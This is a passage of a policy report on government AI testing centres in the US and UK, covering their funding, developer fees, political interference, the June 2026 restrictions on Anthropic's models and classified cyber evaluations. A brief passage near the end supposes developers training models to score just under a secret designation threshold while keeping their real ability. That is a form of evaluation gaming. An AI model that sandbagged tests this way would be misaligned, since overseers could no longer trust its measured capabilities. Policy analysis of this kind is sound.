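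Britain sets departmental budgets for several years at a time, and UK AISI says it has "long-term resourcing commitments". Multi-year funding makes it easier to offer stable jobs and plan research that takes more than a year. A new government can still change these budgets, and a minister can move money within the department.

American officials could find money without waiting for Congress. IFP suggests that NIST reallocate some of its laboratory funding, much of which its leaders can spend as they choose. Raising CAISI's budget to $84 million this way would use about a tenth of the laboratories' 2026 budget, at a time when both the administration and the House propose to cut laboratory funding. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for a secure facility but would be a bad way to pay salaries, as would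 another loan, which only postpones the cost.

Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, which lets one part of the government pay another for services. A department that wanted to use a model could pay for tests of its particular concerns. But the departments paying would choose what to test, and few would pay for a test that mostly benefits the public or other departments. IFP regards such purchases, and staff on loan from other agencies, as stopgaps that couldn't sustain even its limited centre.

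Private gifts could also help pay for evaluation. The EPIC Act, introduced in two successive Congresses, would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept money from companies and philanthropies. IFP thinks the foundation could fund fellowships and partnerships, while appropriations would still pay for the core work.

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which has a similar foundation, stopped a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had pledged most of the money through the foundation. An internal review concluded that contacts between officials and the industry appeared to have biased the study's premise towards finding a health benefit, even though the gifts were routed through a separate body. A foundation that accepted money from AI developers would run the same risk if the money paid for tests of their models. Funding fellowships is safer, provided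 the donor doesn't choose the fellows. Gifts from a philanthropy with firm views about AI would also need limits, since the evaluator might feel pressure to find the dangers the donor expects.

### Charging developers

Taxpayers now pay for tests that help rich companies fix their products. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Congress could charge the developers for the tests instead, as it has done with drug companies since 1992.

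Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it applies for approval of a new drug, and it pays annual fees for products already on sale. An application that includes clinical data now costs more than $4 million, though small businesses can get their first application fee waived. Companies owe the fee whatever the FDA decides, so the agency loses no money by rejecting a drug. In return for the fees, the FDA commits to deadlines, which it negotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the law. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs.

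Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that more staff had shortened drug reviews, and that it made no difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. If that also holds for AI testing, fees are attractive because they are easier to obtain than appropriations, not because they make an agency work harder.

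The evidence on safety is mixed. The auditors found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.1 to 3.5 per cent between the eight years before the fees and the eight years after. But when they compared 1989–1992 with 1997–2000, it rose from 2 to 5.3 per cent. There were so few withdrawals that the result depends heavily on which years are compared. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a later study by Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern. Also in 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee laws had saved at least 140,000 years of patients' lives, while unsafe drugs had led to the loss of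 at most 56,000 years.

This does not prove that the industry captured the agency. Patients, including people with AIDS, had also demanded faster reviews, and they benefited from them. But the fee system did give companies influence over how the agency worked. They helped set its deadlines, and at first the law let the FDA spend the fees only on reviews before approval, not on watching for harm afterwards. Congress began to relax that rule in 2002. The law must also be renewed every five years, and if a dispute with the industry blocked renewal, the agency would have to lay off many of its reviewers.

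AI developers have less reason to pay than drug companies, which can't sell a product without the FDA's approval. A developer can release a model without consulting CAISI, so a charge for each voluntary test would encourage developers to skip the test. Congress would have to require payment from every developer above a certain size, whether or not it submitted a model. If the five companies known to have testing agreements with CAISI split $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million. That is little for companies of their size, but an equal charge would be a heavy burden for a smaller newcomer. A levy based on revenue would be fairer and would do less to protect established firms.

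The drug fees suggest other safeguards. The levy should go to the Treasury or a common fund, so that no company can withhold its share after a harsh report. Congress could set the evaluator's priorities instead of letting officials negotiate them with the industry. It could also let the evaluator spend the money on testing models already in use. It should avoid giving testers a rigid deadline, because they may find the worst flaw on the last day.

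### Reasons to spend less

Developers already test frontier models before every release, and they hire private firms to do more testing. IFP concedes that industry "already excels" at measuring general ability, so its budget assigns few staff to that. An extra government team running similar benchmarks would add little. Work can also be duplicated within the government, since the NSA, the Department of Energy and other parts of NIST have relevant skills. The AI Security and Innovation Act requires the centre's director to avoid unnecessary overlap with NIST's other AI work.

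The objection is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities. Private firms usually lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a developer's test of its own model isn't independent. Governments sometimes need to repeat part of a developer's test to check the result, as an auditor would. The case for a larger budget is therefore strongest when the money pays for work that companies can't do or wouldn't be trusted to do alone.

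CAISI might also be unable to spend a large increase well. Growing from about 28 people to 184 would mean hiring more than five people for every current employee, from a small pool of experts whom developers can pay far more. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, supported more resources for CAISI at a House hearing in July 2026, but said the difficulty was recruitment. Extra money would help CAISI recruit only if it could use the money to raise pay. Raising the budget in steps over three or four years would waste less money.

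A NIST laboratory that lost $84 million would have to drop other measurement work, some of which also supports AI security. But the federal government has money for AI. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the administration promised $5 billion for AI in science while expecting total research funding to fall. IFP's full centre would cost less than 2 per cent of that $5 billion.

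The most serious doubt about spending more on testing is whether anyone would act on the results. Suppose that better testing could lower the yearly chance of a cyber attack that does $10 billion of damage by one percentage point, if developers and officials always acted on the findings. The expected benefit would be $100 million a year, more than the $74 million needed to raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million. If they acted on only half of the findings, the benefit would fall to $50 million, less than the cost of the increase. These numbers are invented, but each dollar spent on testing is worth more when somebody has the power and the will to use the results.

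Transformer makes this argument about CAISI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told the outlet that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Legal powers would change what the centre could do with that money, and closer ties to people in power might too. ABC News reported in November that the centre's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some observers hoped this would bring the centre more money, while critics feared its findings would change to suit the administration or the industry.

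## Political control of evaluators

The critics who fear for CAISSI's findings worry about politicisation, which means distorting an evaluator's work to serve those in power. No government evaluator can avoid politics entirely, because voters elect a government partly to decide which dangers deserve attention, legislators pay for the tests, and ministers take the blame if a model does harm. A definition of politicisation therefore has to allow officials to tell an evaluator what to work on.

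### Direction and interference

In a policy adopted in January 2025, the US Commerce Department promised that scientific findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The policy also banned interference that went against accepted methods or had no scientific justification.

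Under a rule like this, an instruction counts as interference mainly if it depends on what a test finds or is expected to find. A minister who tells testers to prioritize cyber attacks over biological weapons is giving direction, because nobody yet knows what the tests will find, while one who cancels a cyber test because the result would embarrass the government is interfering. Interference can also be legal, as when a president uses a lawful power to dismiss an official in order to get a more favorable report.

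Interference can enter at five points, and each has a legitimate counterpart.

| Point | Direction | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Telling the evaluator which risks to study first | Forbidding a question because of its likely answer |
| Staffing | Appointing a director who shares the government's priorities | Removing testers over an unwelcome finding, or to punish a company |
| Method | Asking for tests that match a real threat | Changing the tasks or the pass mark to get a particular result |
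| Publication | Withholding details that would help an attacker | Delaying or rewriting a report because it is inconvenient |
| Use of results | Overruling a finding for other reasons, such as diplomacy | Telling the public that a finding shows something it doesn't |

A government that ignores a sound report may be acting foolishly, but it hasn't politicised the evaluator, whose work is still intact. Interference is harder to detect the earlier it happens, because a rewritten report leaves behind a first draft, but there is no record of a question that nobody dared to ask.

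Some conservatives think that rules against interference are themselves political. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2025) argued that integrity policies at the Environmental Protection Agency stopped the president's appointees from doing the job the Constitution gives them. Unelected officials could use such policies to protect their own preferences. This is a fair objection to letting an evaluator choose its own priorities, because deciding how much risk to accept involves values as well as facts. But it is a poor argument for letting ministers edit results, because whether a model can write a working exploit is a factual question.

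### A new mission and two short-lived directors

When the Trump administration renamed the American centre CAISI in June 2025, it also changed the centre's stated purpose. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Lutnick said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes this as a shift from "safety" towards "innovation".

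The change was an example of political direction, because Lutnick announced it openly and no particular finding was at stake. It gave the centre two jobs that can conflict, since a body meant to enhance an industry may hesitate to publish bad news about it. But the centre's daily work seems to have changed less than the wording. Two sources told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was still testing models and doing research as it had under Biden.

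Collin Burns's removal in April 2026, four days into the job, is a more serious case. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department's account was milder: an official said it had decided to "move in a different direction". Sources told Mitchell, of the conservative Daily Signal, that the department had picked another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

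A former employer can be a fair reason to turn down a director. Burns would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models, and officials could have worried about bias. But Burns had also worked for OpenAI, whose models the centre also tests, and neither account mentions that as a problem. At the time, the Pentagon was in open dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its technology. If officials removed Burns because of that dispute, they used the centre's staffing to punish a company, which would be politicisation even though they probably broke no law. This explanation is likelier than concern about bias, but it relies on anonymous sources.

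Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and NDTV reported that the administration did not disclose the reason. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April announcement called Fall the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. No published account links his departure to a test result, so the departure isn't evidence of politicisation.

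Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the centre's acting director. The department promised a permanent appointment within weeks but had made none by 8 November. The vacancy still matters because someone running a centre on top of another full-time job has less time to defend its findings in arguments between departments.

The public also learned less about the centre's work. In May, a month before the halt to the centre's public assessments, the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website describing the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that the department did not explain the deletion.

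### Who decided about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government for the first time forced a developer to restrict its most capable models, and the government's own testing centre had little part in the decision. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traces the dispute to a threat some two weeks earlier, after the administration learned that Anthropic had given a foreign organisation access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic described it as a global telecoms company and said Anthropic had withdrawn the access without needing a threat.

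On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy was concerned that users could jailbreak Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (get past their safeguards). Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic but also trains its own models, so restrictions on Anthropic could both hurt and help it commercially. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. Anthropic then disabled both for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

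Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico, as cited by Transformer, listed seven officials who took part in the White House's first response to Mythos, and none of them worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

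There may be an innocent reason why CAISI's own tests, apparently run a few days before the order, seem to have had so little influence. A test of what a model can do doesn't show whether a particular jailbreak works, and Jassy may have called about a problem that CAISI had not examined. A government that hears such a warning can reasonably act first and check afterwards. The order would be harder to defend if CAISI had already studied the jailbreak and found it minor. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable, but Axios does not say who gave that approval or whether CAISI's tests contributed to it.

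The administration gave reasons beyond the danger. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had known about the risk of a jailbreak and released the models anyway, and that it had failed to "honor" the cyber executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier. One White House official said "our hands were tied" and added that the administration's first priority was innovation. A source familiar with the administration's thinking complained about the company's attitude and suggested that the solution might be an approach that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

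These remarks suggest that irritation with Anthropic influenced the officials' decision, though the remarks come from unnamed people with a reason to blame the company. The episode still doesn't meet the definition of politicisation because, on the available evidence, nobody altered or misquoted CAISI's tests. Officials seem to have made the decision without relying on CAISI's testers, who could have informed it.

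The restrictions ended the same way, after Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The department lifted the ban by the end of June, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of American reporting, gives this account and does not mention any government test of those plans. It adds that CAISI was also missing from the list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched in July to coordinate work on software flaws.

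Much less is known about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer writes that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, and that CAISI was again little involved in the decision. The article doesn't report what CAISI found or why officials changed their minds. The delay could have been a sensible pause for testing, a response to political pressure, or both.

### The ban on political interference

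On 19 August 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its scientific integrity policy. NPR compared the two versions and found that the new one omits the promise not to suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes, the ban on unscientific interference, and the commitment to independent review. The department did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

The new policy almost certainly covers CAISSI, though it does not name it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) applies to all of the department's operating units, bureaus and offices, and CAISSI is part of one of them, NIST. Its definition of science includes engineering and experiments, so testing an AI model counts. It binds political appointees as well as career staff. Senator Ron Wyden also treats NIST as affected. His letter to Lutnick (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026) lists NIST among the bodies whose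 data the public relies on and asks what prompted the department to remove the ban.

The policy still forbids falsification, which includes changing or omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. An appointee who lowered a reported CAISSI success rate from 70 per cent to 40 per cent would clearly break the policy. Holding back an accurate report until after an election probably would not break it, although a complainant could argue that the delay violated the policy's general principle of transparency.

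That complaint might not succeed. Under the policy, the Secretary of Commerce chooses the official who handles complaints, and if the Secretary chooses nobody, the Deputy Secretary or a delegate handles them. The official decides within 14 days whether a complaint deserves an investigation, selects the five investigators and makes the final ruling. Complaints about people who work directly under the Secretary or the Deputy go to the department's inspector general instead, which is a real safeguard. Agencies can also use their own procedures if these don't conflict with the department's. The department's policy sets only minimum requirements, so NIST could keep or adopt its own ban on interference.

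The Union of Concerned Scientists' *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity* had similarly criticized the June 2025 White House guidance that the new policy follows. The guidance does not discuss scientific independence or specify who should hold officials accountable for political interference, a job that Biden-era guidance gave to career staff.

The revision probably had little to do with AI. It came one day after the Census Bureau, another Commerce agency, published an unsigned report on voting by non-citizens. NPR reports that the team behind it had ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, a Biden-nominated former director of the bureau, called the report an example of inappropriate influence and said career experts had no part in it. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) accuses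 Lutnick's department of misusing data more widely.

The old ban was also weaker than it looked. A 2025 executive order had told agencies to reverse Biden-era integrity rules, but the ban was still in the department's policy in June, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing. Either officials had a non-political reason for stopping publication or the ban did not restrain them.

### Closer to the White House

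In October 2026 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, which, if true, means the White House didn't simply take it over.

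The informal reporting line that ABC News described in November may be a later stage of the same plan. ABC's account comes from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current employees.

The events of June support the administration's argument. CAISI had run its tests, but its director was not among the officials who decided what to do about Mythos. A centre whose leaders work beside those officials could correct them before they act, and it might also attract more money. The White House's new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, could use such help. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it has to work through agencies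 that do.

Political officials who see findings early have more chances to change them, and testers who work near those officials soon learn what they hope to read. A test result could also help one side in a dispute between these officials and embarrass the other. In June, Axios reported a deepening conflict between Cairncross and Bessent over the government's response to AI.

A government may choose where its evaluator reports, so neither the planned move nor the informal reporting is politicisation. The informality is still a problem because it leaves little record of who asked for what. The Commerce Department's integrity policy doesn't solve this, because it covers people at the department but not White House officials. The centre could get most of the benefits of working closely with the White House at less risk if its staff finished and dated each finding before briefing officials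 there, and if NIST kept the final say over the text.

### How Britain compares

The British government also renamed its evaluator and directed it to change its emphasis. In February 2025 it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks to security and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some critics suspected that ministers wanted to please the new administration in Washington. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a letter about the institute that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. UK AISI has continued to study whether models can escape control.

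UK AISI is at least as close to political power as its American counterpart. Jade Leung advises the Prime Minister and helps run the institute, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. These links bring influence, but they also create a conflict of interest, because an adviser who helped design a policy may later have to present test results that show it isn't working. Leung's double role is at least public, so Parliament and the press can take it into account.

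The letter that the institute's directors sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 seems at first to prove that they can speak freely. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they warned that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. Burnham read this passage and others to MPs, according to Byrne.

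However, the warning suited the Prime Minister. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency and had already consulted other leaders and the AI companies. He used the letter to introduce four principles, one of which is independent verification of developers' safety work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the official statement on the policy, came out ten minutes before the letter. This doesn't suggest that ministers influenced the letter's content, and a government that wanted to play down the risks would be unlikely to publish it. But the letter can't show whether the institute could publish a finding that ministers disliked. A better test would be a report that contradicted a minister's claim about the safety of a model the government uses.

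### Tests of political content

Some governments test what models say about politics. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions. Their model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The 5 per cent limit keeps a model from passing by refusing everything. The objection to these tests is that the rule itself amounts to censorship, even if an honest evaluator applies them accurately.

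The American rules are narrower. An executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but developers can still sell other models to everyone else. That month's AI Action Plan also called for CAISI to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions, which it did in its evaluation of DeepSeek. Neutrality is hard to measure because people disagree about which answers are neutral. Whoever writes the marking guide largely decides the result, and a new government could reverse that result by changing the guide, even if the models stayed the same. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing their questions and using graders with opposing political views.

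### What a law could protect

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, which, as Transformer points out, would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of the centre. But that change alone would have prevented few of the events of 2026. The White House could still have removed Burns, and Lutnick could still have signed the order against Anthropic without consulting the centre.

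Decisions like the one in June would change only if Congress required officials to obtain the centre's assessment before restricting a model, or soon afterwards in an emergency, and to explain in writing any departure from it. Anthropic wants something similar, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. Anthropic has an interest in slowing such orders, but a written process would also protect the government from accusations of retaliation.

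A fixed term would give the director of the AI testing centre limited protection from dismissal. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes American employment figures, has a four-year term, but Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, accusing her of rigging the data. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website calls the accusation false. It also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses the centre, dismissed the independence of statistical agencies as "nonsense".

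Congress could go further and allow the head of a testing centre to be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Court has accepted such protection for some lower officials with limited duties, and the head of a small testing centre might qualify.

A duty to notify Congress and give reasons is easier to defend in court, but a president might ignore it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Such a duty would still have forced the White House either to explain Burns's removal in writing or to break the law openly.

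Some legislators would rather move the centre. The Act calls for a study of whether it should leave NIST for another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. Transformer's sources say members of Congress have also discussed the Departments of Energy, War and State. They reason that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department is probably the best of the three, because it has experience of national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War has declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so any harsh finding it made about Anthropic's models would look like part of that dispute. Moving the centre might reduce commercial pressure, but it would do little about political pressure because all three departments answer to the same president.

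The Great American AI Act, a draft bill, would give the centre a much larger budget and move it out of NIST, but keep it in the Commerce Department. The bill would also let the centre license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety claims. Developers would have to hire one but could ignore its advice. This licensing power would give the centre the influence it lacked in June, but also give politicians a stronger reason to control it. An administration that wanted to punish a developer could threaten its auditor's licence.

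In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the UK government promised to make UK AISI a statutory body, according to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a regulator with the power to license developers. At the end of November 2026, the institute was still part of a government department. Its freedom to publish therefore depends on ministers, and a future government could restrict that freedom without asking Parliament.

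## Classified testing and withheld results

In June 2026, about a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The order makes a new set of government cyber tests classified, so only people with a security clearance may see them. Far fewer people can notice errors in a secret test than in a public one, though the secret test can be just as accurate.

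### What the order sets up

The testing scheme takes up one section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a benchmark and a framework for using it, in consultation with the White House and NIST.

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities" and has a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify the threshold, so the public doesn't know how capable a model must be to qualify. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order doesn't name NIST for this step. Read literally, "such a determination" means setting the threshold, but commentators generally assume that the director also decides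 whether a particular model exceeds it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The 30 days come before the partners' access, although several news reports placed them immediately before public release. The partners get early access so they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that may need help with this work.

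A developer may refuse access but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had mismeasured its model would need some other law to challenge the result.

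### An unclassified framework that nobody published

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been completed by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff went through the framework with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present.

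The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so the administration could publish it. The official told Axios that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

A few details leaked. The White House told American companies that the framework's tests would not cover open-weight models from China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. The exclusion is understandable, because a framework built on cooperation has little to offer when the developer is in a rival country and anyone can download the model. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said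 the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for such models.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Publishing it would have shown whether the White House was following a standing rule or improvising when it asked in September for new models to be kept from UK AISI.

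The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents anyway.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the framework is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only". Under the order's text, participation is voluntary, but the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so a developer might reasonably doubt that it could safely refuse. Seeing the framework's terms, such as what happens to a company that declines, would help settle the question.

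### What CAISI stopped publishing

The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

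The sources gave the order as the only reason for the pause. The Journal also described growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons, but only as background. The White House gave no public reason, and its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, so the pause may have had as much to do with rivalry between agencies as with security.

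If the pause was only for setting up the new process, it should have ended soon after the framework was finished in August. But on 8 November ABC News reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

That description is too broad. On 17 July NIST released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out the same month. On the centre's home page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST still lists the GLM-5.2 report under news and says the centre leads "unclassified evaluations".

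Guidance on methods continued too. On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. Two weeks later came NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre's draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users, which is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

Some results for American models were still published. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside those of the Chinese model. The centre ran its ability tests on versions of the American models that lacked some of their safeguards and weren't available to the public, so developers were still giving it special access after the halt.

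CAISI seems to have stopped publishing reports on American models, with none known since June. It's hard to say how much the public lost, because nobody outside government knows which reports were awaiting release. Even before the halt, many of the centre's public evaluations were of Chinese models, including a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May.

Pausing every report would be ordinary direction, because the decision wouldn't depend on what the tests found. Exempting only reports on Chinese models comes closer to interference, because officials can predict that those reports will mostly favour American products. A report on a flaw in an American model could embarrass a company or the government that allowed its sale.

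### Comparing models when half the results are missing

Suppose an evaluator tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious flaw in three of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers may wrongly conclude that Chinese models are flawed more often, even though everything published is true.

The GLM-5.2 report is better than that because it includes American scores, and its main conclusion, that the model trails the American frontier, is well supported. Its results table has no column for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 or Fable 5, however. The choice of American model makes a large difference to the size of the gap. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 solved 48.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent. CAISI uses a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The distance between two models on a single test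 is therefore 400 × log₁₀ of the ratio of their odds:

- Opus 4.8: (0.484/0.516) ÷ (0.393/0.607) ≈ 1.45, or about 64 points ahead of GLM-5.2
- GPT-5.5: (0.705/0.295) ÷ (0.393/0.607) ≈ 3.69, or about 227 points ahead

The centre's charts combine many tests, so these figures only illustrate the effect. If the newest American models stay out of public reports, the Chinese ones will look closer to the frontier than they are. Reports of safeguards, by contrast, are biased in the American models' favour. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. That is useful to know, but an American model may have other weaknesses that testers would have no reason to look for when evaluating GLM-5.2.

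The problem will grow if the NSA's tests become the government's main measure of American models. The government would then score American models in secret on one set of tests and Chinese open-weight models in public on another. A hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese model could not compare them, although officials with a clearance still could.

There are still good reasons to keep publishing the Chinese results. Businesses can already download these models, and Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* argues that restricting them without published evidence "looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments". Those governments may also find the evidence more convincing if the same agency publicly criticises American models.

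### Why a government might keep results secret

The simplest argument for withholding results is that they can guide attackers. A report that one model is unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems helps criminals choose which model to use and foreign spies choose which weights to steal. A description of a jailbreak is even more dangerous until the developer has fixed it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) notes that private testing before release gives the developer time to do that. Realistic cyber tests written by the NSA could also reveal which software flaws and attack methods the agency knows about.

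Published tests also lose their value, and the GLM-5.2 report gives some evidence of this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Mythos Preview 89.6 per cent, a gap of 14 points. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the gap was 38 points. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on the private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Training on leaked answers may explain only part of the difference, because the tests use different tasks and the public one leaves strong models little room to improve. But a government relying on the public test would have thought GLM-5.2 was much closer to Mythos Preview than the private test suggests.

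Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for developers to stay just below it on purpose. If they knew that a score of 50 per cent triggered designation, a developer could train a model to score 49 per cent on the tested tasks while keeping most of its real ability.

Developers may also share more if the information stays confidential. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the scheme to face detailed questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of their own adversarial tests. Few would answer fully if a competitor could read the answers. The earlier agreements between NIST and the developers did not provide for public transparency either, so confidentiality was already part of the terms of voluntary access. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the federal systems storing so much sensitive material could become a target.

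These arguments justify withholding the test questions, the threshold, the working exploits and the trade secrets. They are much weaker as reasons to withhold the framework, because publishing a rule about how long the government keeps a model, or who qualifies as a trusted partner, would not help anyone attack a power grid.

### What goes wrong out of sight

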